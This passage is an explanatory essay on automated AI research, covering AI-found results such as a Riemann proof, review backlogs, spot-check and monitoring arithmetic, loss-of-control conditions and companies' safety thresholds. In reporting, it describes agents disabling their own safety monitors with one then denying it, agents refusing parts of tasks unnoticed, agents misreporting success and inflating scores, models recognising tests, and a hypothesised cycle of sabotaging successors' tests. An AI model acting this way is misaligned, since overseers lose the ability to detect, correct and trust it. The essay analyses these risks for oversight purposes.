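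The edits can also jointly affect something the search did not measure. If each edit reduced the amount of a model's reasoning that its monitors can read by 0.1%, no single test would detect the change. After a thousand edits, the monitors could read only about 37% (0.999^1000) of what they could read at the start.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where certain zeros of a function lie, which determines how regularly prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no paper explaining the argument. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

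Other people confirmed the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. A computer alone cannot settle whether the formal statement is correct, because a Lean certificate doesn't show that a statement means what its reader thinks it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Here, experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's standard library.

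Explaining the proof is much slower. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Volunteers tried to delete code that the final theorem did not use, but removed at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

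Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions. One has about 76,000 lines, as short as they could make it. The other has about 300,000 lines, including documentation and guides that make it easier for people to follow. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all accepted it.

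The rewrite largely solved the problem of length. At a thousand lines a day, one person would need about 68 working years to read the original and less than four months to read the compact edition. The remaining difficulty is mathematical. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and traces the main difficulty to one estimate. The steps from that estimate to the hypothesis are well understood, so people already have a partial explanation.

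In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI's argument is not a proof because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Their definition describes what mathematicians want from a proof, but the Riemann hypothesis is true whichever definition one prefers. A readable argument can also be wrong. Torres describes a 940-page human-written proof of the same hypothesis, posted the same day, in which readers using AI models reported problems within hours.

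People can understand a result much sooner when it is closer to existing work. In August 2026 Claude proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them. The previous best proven figure was about 42%. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the argument and how it related to earlier results while Claude and another employee were still translating it into Lean.

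| Discovery | Confirmed | Reproduced | Explained | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Yes | Yes | Largely, after about eight months | Partly, from experiments |
| DiscoRL | Yes, on games | The procedure, but not the exact rule | In part | No |
| A thousand changes | The total gain only | Yes, by applying all of them | Separately, but not together | No |
| Riemann proof | Yes, within a day | Only as rewritten code | In outline | Not yet |

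People later understood Lion better because they could shorten it and then analyse it with algebra. They have also begun to understand the Riemann proof. For discoveries like these, the fourth premise is mainly a claim about delay, which matters if the company builds on a discovery before people understand it. If a new model takes six months to develop and an explanation takes eight, the company will finish a model that uses the discovery two months before the explanation is ready.

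The Riemann proof is also an unusually favourable case for accepting a result without understanding it, since the certificate covers everything the theorem claims. Nobody can issue a similar certificate for a training method, because tests cover only the models and data that somebody tried. People who adopt the method need some explanation to judge whether the gain will hold elsewhere.

### Is human-made deep learning any better understood?

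One objection is that people have never understood deep learning very well either. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tested new versions of a layer that many language models now use. He offered no explanation for their success, attributing it to "divine benevolence". Batch normalisation, a popular technique from 2015, came with the explanation that it steadied the inputs to each layer. But in 2018 Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues deliberately made those inputs unsteady and found that the technique still worked well.

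The objection rules out a strict version of the fourth premise. If following a method needed a full explanation, people would have been unable to follow AI methods long before agents could do research. Bodkin and colleagues accept this point, and their proposal doesn't require anyone to explain a model's behaviour better than the field as a whole can.

Even so, researchers who develop a method by hand know what they changed, what they tried first and which results surprised them. They can use that knowledge when something goes wrong, even if they have no theory of why the method works. Agents log the same history in detail, but the logs help only if somebody reads them. Human methods also arrived slowly enough for many laboratories to test each one, and researchers had three years to discover that the usual account of batch normalisation was mistaken. A private search that adopts several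 changes a day leaves no time for this kind of testing.

DiscoRL is harder to follow than a conventional method because people can read neither the trained network nor the rule used to train it. With a conventional method, they can at least read the rule.

### A swarm of agents and two reviewers

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), of Purdue University, found that the volume of output quickly becomes a problem when agents work on whole fields of research. They gave the agents a description of each field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. The agents, which ran mainly on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, chose their own problems and had to get every result reviewed by a new agent with no memory of the work.

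Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the companies' metered prices. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the researchers could read in a week.

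Gusev and Bernal Neira checked part of this material and found no major scientific error. A computer had verified some of the proofs, but the researchers had not yet checked that the formal statements matched the claims in the drafts. They also could not say how many of the results were new or useful. Reviewing all 53 items would take one person more than seven months at three working days per item, and about two and a half months even at one day per item.

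The agents caught some serious mistakes themselves. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. An agent then found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the original certificates remained valid. After repairs and a new run, the total was 203. The researchers do not know whether they would have found the fault themselves, because no person had looked at that work before the agents corrected it.

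The two researchers struggled to follow the results mostly because there were so many. They had chosen fields close to their own or their colleagues', so difficulty was less of a problem, though they suspect that some results may be beyond them. The experiment did not involve AI research, and nobody has reviewed enough of the output to say how good it is. It is still direct evidence that two experts can lose track of a search that costs less than a junior researcher's salary.

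Gusev and Bernal Neira think people can stay in control of research they cannot follow. No chess player can follow the best chess programs, but people still decide what to use them for. Gusev and Bernal Neira would rely on machine checks, agent reviewers with a measured error rate, and enough human experts to audit a sample. Adding more agent reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would, because similar models miss the same errors. According to one study they cite, a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, nine independent reviewers would all miss the same error in about one in 50,000 cases, while two would both miss it in 9% of cases.

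### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people still understand their company's research. In a comprehension audit, independent experts with long-term access to the company pick a piece of work and question the people who directed it and accepted its results. The work can be an experiment, a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or hundreds of separate edits that serve one purpose. The people responsible for the thousand changes would therefore have to answer questions about them as a whole.

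| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, how the software behaves, how and why the team made its decisions | Thorough |
| Main findings, analysis of the results | Good familiarity |
| The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | No more than is usual in the field |

The audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The team gets little notice, and the meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No one has to know everything, as long as somebody can answer questions about each important point. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, so last-minute study doesn't count.

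A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap, or fail. After a failure, the team must stop developing that work, and the company may not release or internally use any system that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they do not know.

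If auditors choose n pieces of work at random and a share f of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25% of pieces would fail an audit, 17 random audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in a thousand would fail, the chance is 1.7%. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company is losing its understanding in general, but they will probably miss a single dangerous change unless the auditors have another reason to look at it.

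The exemption for model internals also creates a problem for auditing discoveries like DiscoRL. If the auditors treat its learned rule as part of a model, the team can pass without knowing what the rule does. If they treat the rule as software, no team could pass. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the audits at a company and acknowledge that the grading criteria need work. Companies under competitive pressure might also weaken the audits, or choose lenient auditors, unless a government required the audits.

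### Whether AI-written explanations help

AI could also explain its own discoveries. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems and had a second version ready two days after Alpöge's announcement. It covers the steps from one main inequality to the hypothesis, but the inequality rests on thirteen assumptions that the guide doesn't prove. Rubinstein states this clearly. Without that warning, a reader could finish the guide thinking they had understood the proof when the hardest part was missing.

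Experiments on learning give mixed results. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a study in which unrestricted access to AI harmed students. A tutor that gave only hints avoided the harm, but those students later did no better on their own than students who had had no AI. They also mention a more encouraging example from Go, where human players made better and more original moves after superhuman programs appeared. However, Go players test what they learn in games against other people.

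Researchers can test an explanation by asking people who have read it to predict, without AI, what will happen in an experiment that removes part of the method or trains a larger model. If they do no better than people who haven't read it, the explanation gave them only the feeling of understanding. Explanations written by people need this test too, since the early account of batch normalisation would have failed it.

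AI-written explanations carry an extra risk when the agent that made the discovery also writes the explanation. In InnovationEval, Sol's report left out the repeated runs that had inflated its score. A careful reader could have understood every sentence of that report and still been wrong about why the method seemed to work. Mathematicians can check an explanation of the Riemann proof against the Lean code, but checking an explanation of a training method requires going back to the experiments. That takes time and computing, so explanations help more with a single difficult discovery than with a backlog of 45 papers.

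## How oversight falls behind, and when that becomes loss of control

The fifth premise of the worry is that checks fail once people cannot follow a search, and that people then lose control of AI development. But oversight can fall behind for a long time without loss of control if the unchecked work is sound or somebody can still undo it. The premise therefore needs separate evidence that oversight is falling behind and that people could not recover from the result.

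In Chan and colleagues' terms, the oversight gap is

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The need for oversight depends on the stakes as well as on how much there is to read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person at least 3,500 years to read. But a computer verified the result, so mathematicians can rely on it without reading the rest of the output. A ten-line change to the way a company trains its next model may need far more oversight.

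Oversight achieved is the checking and correcting that people and their tools actually do. It can be much less than they could do, because a company may skip a check to save time or money.

### What automation does to each side

| | Ways to widen the gap | Ways to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions. They may make new kinds of error. Faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. | More capable AI may make fewer errors than people do. |
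| Oversight achieved | Companies employ fewer researchers, who do less hands-on work. Time pressure makes people careless. | Agents take over routine work and leave detailed logs. AI tools review their work around the clock. |

When agents free up researchers' time, the gap between research and oversight narrows only if people spend that time on review. Suppose a team spends a tenth of its time on review, and agents take over half of its other work. If the team puts all the freed time into review, it can review 5.5 times as much as before. If it uses that time to run more experiments instead, it has more to review and no extra time to review it.

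Automated review is the best reason to think the gap could narrow. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did) and found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). Reading those transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 4,000 working years. AI can also block an agent's actions before they happen. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions in August, or over 20,000.

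An AI reviewer also creates some new demand, because somebody has to find out how often it is wrong.

### A backlog that keeps growing

If a search produces more changes than people can review, the number waiting grows every week:

backlog after t weeks = (changes per week − reviews per week) × t

Suppose a search produces 60 changes a week and the reviewers can handle 50. The backlog grows by ten changes every week, so after a year 520 are waiting, and a new one waits more than ten weeks to be reviewed.

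Now suppose an AI reviewer clears nine tenths of the changes and passes the rest to people. They see only six a week, and no backlog forms until the search produces more than 500 changes a week. If output doubles every six months, it will reach that level in about a year and a half. As long as output keeps growing, a filter that always clears the same share can only delay a backlog.

Simon Lermen estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that 10,000 agents would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Lermen assumes each agent writes 1,000 tokens per second, which looks too high. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 41 tokens per second, and at that rate the agents would write about 400 times as much as the researchers could read. Either way, people would have to rely on summaries that leave out nearly everything. Lermen also expects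 the ratio to grow about a hundredfold in four years as companies add chips.

Few companies would let a review queue grow for a year. Pistillo and colleagues expect overwhelmed reviewers either to approve work without properly checking it or to hand more of the checking to AI. They quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The queue then gets shorter, but the company is using work that nobody has properly checked.

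### The chance that a spot check finds a fault

A company that cannot review everything can check a random sample. The reasoning is the same as for comprehension audits, but here f is the share of changes that people check. If k changes are bad, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 10, the chance that reviewers catch at least one bad change is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. About nine times out of ten, they find nothing wrong and all ten bad changes go through.

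| Share of changes checked | 1 bad change | 10 bad changes | 100 bad changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

People would have to check about 26% of all changes to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad ones. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad change they see. If they recognise only half, the 10% chance falls to about 5%.

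Spot checks work much better for common faults. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In about 2% of them, or roughly 170, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by reporting that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one. A random 1% sample of the sessions would have an 82% chance of including at least one such case, but would include fewer than two on average. The company would therefore probably learn that the problem exists but miss nearly every case.

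That may be enough if the company responds by rechecking all the sessions. A single backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets someone get around a system's controls, would probably still go undetected.

### What the Handoff figures measure

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to establish how much oversight companies have already given up. They call the transfer of AI research from people to agents a "handoff", and divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Execution means doing the work, such as writing code or filtering training data. Review means checking what agents do. Decision-making means choosing research directions and approving major steps, such as a large training run or a release. They consider the handoff complete only when agents do all of this without people.

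Execution is the most automated part of research. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent time for every human workday in November, up from 3.1 in August.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February, according to the report. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic produced this figure by collecting about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level, so Anthropic's models were rating their own contribution.

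"Leads" corresponds to AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, so people still supervise and approve the work. Claude did not reach AL5 in any work Anthropic measured.

The 26% suggests that people now make fewer of the small decisions within a task. It doesn't support the conclusion Pistillo and colleagues draw in their summary, that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, including those about safety and release. An agent can lead a programming task from start to finish without deciding anything about a release. Later in the report, Pistillo and colleagues themselves describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handoff, with people still setting the overall direction and approving major steps.

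An average can also hide extremes. If the work that Claude leads is concentrated in a few lines of research, rather than spread evenly across projects that all still involve people, agents may already lead every task in those lines. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each type of task and to identify any line of research that agents lead throughout.

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for how Anthropic chooses the 50.

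The 50 transcripts that specialists read, out of 100,000, are those with the highest priority, not a random sample. A second automatic stage removes false alarms before the specialists read what remains (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report*, 2026). If ten of the 100,000 transcripts were dangerous, a random 50 would have only a 0.5% chance of including any of them. Reading the top 50 could be worth more than reading thousands at random if the monitors rank transcripts well, but the human readers add very little if the ranking is bad.

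People catch a dangerous transcript only if a monitor flags it, the filter passes it on, and the reader recognises the danger. If each step works 90% of the time, people catch 73% of such transcripts. The real rates are unknown. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which AI summarises the transcripts and people review them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the whole process by planting known faults in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Officials test airport security staff in the United States in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

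People reviewed an estimated 0.001% to 0.01% of OpenAI's coding sessions. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* provides the basis for this estimate: the company's monitor referred about 1,000 conversations to people over roughly five months, out of tens of millions. Many of the 1,000 came from staff who were deliberately testing the monitor, and none reached the highest level of severity. A low rate of human review can therefore mean either that people are overwhelmed or that the monitor found little to worry about.

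These percentages cover only dedicated safety review, not the supervision engineers do as part of their ordinary work, so they understate how much agent activity people see. The report's summary makes this unclear by putting human review of all agent activity below 0.01%.

Pistillo and colleagues also calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people read 50 a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks, or almost two years, to clear. But 50 is the number that the filter usually passes on, not the most that people could read, and the researchers accept that staff might work faster in an emergency.

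### From falling behind to losing control

Oversight has already failed in small ways without leading to loss of control. According to a news story on the brokerage site Webull, Claude agents at Anthropic refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. People could still correct the problem when they found it.

For a gap in oversight to become a lasting loss of control, three more things have to be true:

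1. The unchecked work contains a serious flaw, or the agents doing it are misaligned.
2. The fault passes into later models.
3. Nobody can stop or reverse it in time.

The same flaw in a developer's processes can be more serious when its models are more capable. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but that the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable models.

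A fault in a failed experiment usually goes no further, but it can reach the next model if it affects the training data, the rewards used in training, or a test that decides which version the company keeps. The Webull story describes a fault of this kind, in which Anthropic accidentally included the model's private reasoning in reward calculations for at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rewarding that reasoning can teach a model to write whatever scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic discovered the leak and is trying to reduce it to below 0.1%.

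Misaligned agents could pass on faults deliberately. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which such an agent influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that might reveal the successor's misalignment, producing a more capable agent that is equally misaligned. Nobody has observed a full cycle, and the argument depends on an agent having goals consistent enough to favour a particular kind of successor. But testing may not rule out a misaligned agent that could start the cycle. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one its researchers trained to be misaligned.

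How long a company has to reverse a fault depends on how fast it builds new models. Suppose people discover a fault nine months after it enters the training process. By then, a company that finishes a model every six months has one model that inherited the fault, while a company that finishes one every two months has four and may be using the latest to investigate the problem.

Even when monitoring works well, stopping a fault can also take much longer than noticing it, and an agent can do a great deal in the meantime. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

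OpenAI's agents have also weakened the monitoring itself. In October 2026 the company disclosed two cases from routine programming work. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, and one then falsely denied what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

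OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for this behaviour. The agents may have been trying too hard to finish their tasks, rather than trying to escape oversight. Whatever the reason, an agent that switches off a monitor makes its later mistakes harder to find. The conditions for losing control are therefore not independent, because the same agent can introduce a fault and remove the means of detecting it.

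Pistillo and colleagues call an event "bounded" loss of control if it does great damage but people can still contain it. They put this year's incidents in that category, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. These incidents are strong evidence that agents can act against their developers' wishes, but the developers were able to respond, and it is much harder to lose control over the whole course of AI development.

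Today a company can go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one, or pause. In Lermen's account of loss of control, a misaligned system far more capable than people might hide its intentions, resist correction and prevent anyone from replacing it, which would leave the company none of these options. Such a system would need abilities well beyond those that made the agents in the October cases hard to monitor. A company could lose these options sooner, and in a more ordinary way, if it no longer knew which of thousands of changes had caused a fault, or if every earlier model it had kept had the same fault.

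### Whether automation favours capability over safety

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than safety research. That would leave people less time to close the oversight gap than if both sped up equally.

Agents do best when software can score their work, and capability research has many scores of this kind. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best models improved from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to define, and a good score on a test of either may not mean much, because a model that detects the test can behave well just while it is being tested.

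There is some evidence that models recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of test transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. Misbehaviour increased modestly when they suppressed the internal signal, so the model's good results depended partly on recognising the test.

Models can fake a high capability score, though Lermen suggests they cannot. Agents in InnovationEval inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Researchers can expose that trick by running the method again on new seeds, but repeating an alignment test doesn't help if the model recognises the test every time.

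Safety research can fall behind capability research even if automation speeds up both. Suppose a dangerous capability and the safeguard against it each need two more years of work at today's pace, so they would arrive together. If automation makes capability research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast, the capability arrives after six months and the safeguard after a year. For the six months in between, the capability exists without the safeguard.

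The best evidence against Lermen is Anthropic's August study, in which agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models and the gains held up on tests the agents had not seen. Automation can therefore benefit safety research that has good benchmarks. It is less certain how far this extends to the most capable models. Lermen cites research on openly available models which found that larger ones are better at recognising when they are being tested, so methods that look successful on small models may be harder to judge on large ones. Some questions also have no benchmark yet, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

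The asymmetry would also weaken automated review, the most promising way to deal with the backlog. People who cannot read what agents produce need AI monitors they can trust, and building such monitors is a problem for alignment research.

### Reasons to expect that people will keep control

People still make the major decisions at AI companies. An unattended search can propose a thousand changes, but it cannot put them into a released model unless someone has given it that power. This is a substantial safeguard, so people who fall behind on the details do not automatically lose control.

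Human oversight works less well if agents prepare the evidence on which people decide. Agents already help create the tests for new models and summarise the results. In one trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, each person's AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agents' influence is unclear. Comprehension audits, described earlier, are one way to check for such influence.

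Companies can also pause, and some have. Anthropic stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It built a new monitor before restarting most of them and kept some paused until people could review them manually. OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

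But both had already found a problem. A company has no particular reason to pause for a fault that nobody has noticed, and keeping people in the process already slows the work a lot. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so they could finish up to five times as fast if they didn't have to wait.

Errors tend to slow a search down, which is another reason for optimism. An agent that writes faulty code gets crashes and poor scores, and one that relies on its own false results wastes later experiments. Amazon's cataloguing agent lost 11 experiments in a row to a problem it failed to identify. A search that is getting worse may therefore stall before it gets far ahead of its overseers.

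This protects people only from errors that affect the score, not from side effects such as a model that is harder to monitor. If 1% of accepted changes have such a side effect, there is an 87% chance that 200 accepted changes include at least one. Misaligned agents would not necessarily slow the search either, because they could improve a model while also giving it goals its developers did not intend.

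## Ways to keep a long search under human control

Whoever starts a search can decide in advance how long it runs, how much compute it may use, what it may change, and who has to approve the result. Most of the searches described so far had at least one of these limits. Each limit affects only one or two of the five premises, so a company needs several of them for real protection.

| Limit | Premise it acts on | Cost in speed | How it could fail |
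|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (long unattended runs) | The search waits for a reviewer | People restart the search without reading the log |
| Compute | 3 (improvements speed up later ones) | Fewer experiments | Cheaper experiments loosen the limit |
| Permitted changes | 4 (people cannot follow the results) | The search misses better solutions | A permitted change has a side effect |
| Protected evaluator | 2 (real improvements) | Almost none, unless the evaluator breaks | The score measures the wrong thing |
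| Held-out tests | 2, and partly 5 (checks fail) | Extra training runs | The search gradually fits the tests |
| Approval before wider use | 5, and partly 3 | A delay before the next model | People approve what they do not understand |

A protected evaluator and held-out tests do not stop a search from finding real improvements. They stop a company from acting on false ones.

### Time, compute and permitted changes

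A search that runs for T days and then waits r days for a review loses r/(T + r) of its calendar time, so stopping every week for a one-day review loses an eighth. If each trial takes a day, the reviewer has at most seven changes to read, compared with up to 21 after a three-week run. With five-minute trials, a single GPU can run 2,016 experiments in a week, so a limit on the number of accepted changes would control the reviewer's workload better than a limit on days.

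Stopping a search often loses less progress than expected because searches stall. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, stopping Muse Spark 1.1 after its first day would have lost very little. Amazon's cataloguing agent made further progress only after people redirected it.

A compute limit slows the feedback between improvements, but it becomes less restrictive as the search succeeds. If the search finds a method that halves the compute per experiment, the same limit allows twice as many experiments, and somebody has to lower it to keep the pace constant. Lifland and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues cite, would cap all the compute a company uses for capabilities research, so that the company couldn't get around the limit by starting more searches.

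Restricting what the search may change makes its results easier to follow. When AlphaEvolve worked on Google's matrix kernel, it could change only how the kernel divided the matrices, so engineers knew that the mathematics had stayed the same. But restrictions can also greatly limit what the search achieves. Amazon's retrieval agent beat the engineers only once it could rewrite the whole training script.

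A permitted change can still have an unwanted effect. For example, a company could forbid changes that move a model's reasoning out of readable text, but the search might still make that text less informative by changing the mix of training data. Whoever writes the list of permitted changes has to foresee such effects, which is hardest in the research where a search is most likely to find something new.

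### Protected evaluators and held-out tests

A company can protect an evaluator by running it on a machine that the agents cannot alter. This has almost no downside while the evaluator works. When AIDE²'s scoring script crashed, the agent patched it and carried on. If the script had been locked, the search would have had to wait for a person, but people could then be sure that the agent had not weakened its own test.

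Protection does nothing about a badly chosen score. Amazon's agent never touched its evaluator when it split books into groups of one.

Held-out tests catch more of these problems, but they take a lot of computing. Confirming one recipe with eight full nanochat runs takes about 115 GPU-hours, enough for 1,382 five-minute trials. The company also has to keep the tests separate from the search. If the company runs them every night and shows the agent the results, they become part of the score the agent is trying to improve.

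These tests can also cover what the score leaves out, such as how much of a model's reasoning its monitors can read. To measure this, they should compare each new version with the model from before the search began. If each change removes 0.1% of the readable reasoning, the loss from one version to the next looks like noise, but a comparison with the original after 100 changes shows a loss of 9.5%. As with all alignment tests, though, a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it.

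### Approval before a result reaches a larger model

A search that improves a small model has no effect on the agent that runs it until someone uses the result to train the next agent. A company can therefore interrupt the feedback loop by requiring a person to approve each result before it goes into a larger model. A two-week review adds about 8% to a six-month development cycle. If the cycle shrinks to two months, the same review adds 23%, so the temptation to skip it grows as research speeds up.

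The approval gate fails if people approve results they cannot judge, or rely on summaries written by the agents that produced the results. Comprehension audits are meant to catch this. In another check, which Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming, a company directs an AI to sabotage experiments and sees whether its normal oversight detects the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests the automated monitors, not the understanding of the people who use them.

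Lifland and colleagues would require companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. Suppose the first new model takes six months to develop, and each later one takes half as long because its predecessor helps build it. Four models then take 11.25 months. With a three-month wait before each model may help with the next, they take 20.25 months, and no model can arrive less than three months after its predecessor. A company could try to evade the rule by calling a new model an update of an old one. The wait would also delay any safety research that needs the new model.

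Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists some such limits among the company's safeguards: sandboxes (closed environments in which agents work), reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block dangerous actions. But the people who set the limits on a run decide how strict they are, and those people usually want the run to succeed.

### What the companies' thresholds would trigger

The three leading companies have each published a policy that sets thresholds for automated AI research and describes what the company will do when it reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) sets a threshold that the company can reach in either of two ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) treats acceleration and automation separately.

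| Company | Threshold | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet its High standard |
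| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a safety case, including for large-scale internal use |
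| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | The same, with a higher level of security |

Anthropic's threshold applies when progress reaches twice its normal pace, and OpenAI's Critical threshold applies at about five times, although the two companies measure progress differently. OpenAI promises to stop development at that point, while Anthropic would continue under closer watch. Google DeepMind gives no number, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had crossed its threshold.

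Anthropic's central measure is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, training that departs from its published principles, and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. This would help most with the fifth premise, since people can't reverse a fault until somebody finds it. But the company would depend on the quality of its AI monitors even more than it does now.

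Alongside these plans, Anthropic sets out stricter recommendations for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including its own chief executive and attackers backed by the most capable states, could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Because AI may have done much of the research behind such an argument, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. This can become relevant soon, since the August risk report already includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment.

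Anthropic will not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors do not. Until February 2026, it had promised to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, but that condition is unlikely to be met while several companies are close together.

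The argument about competition is reasonable, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them slows down. It also suits a company that wants to continue.

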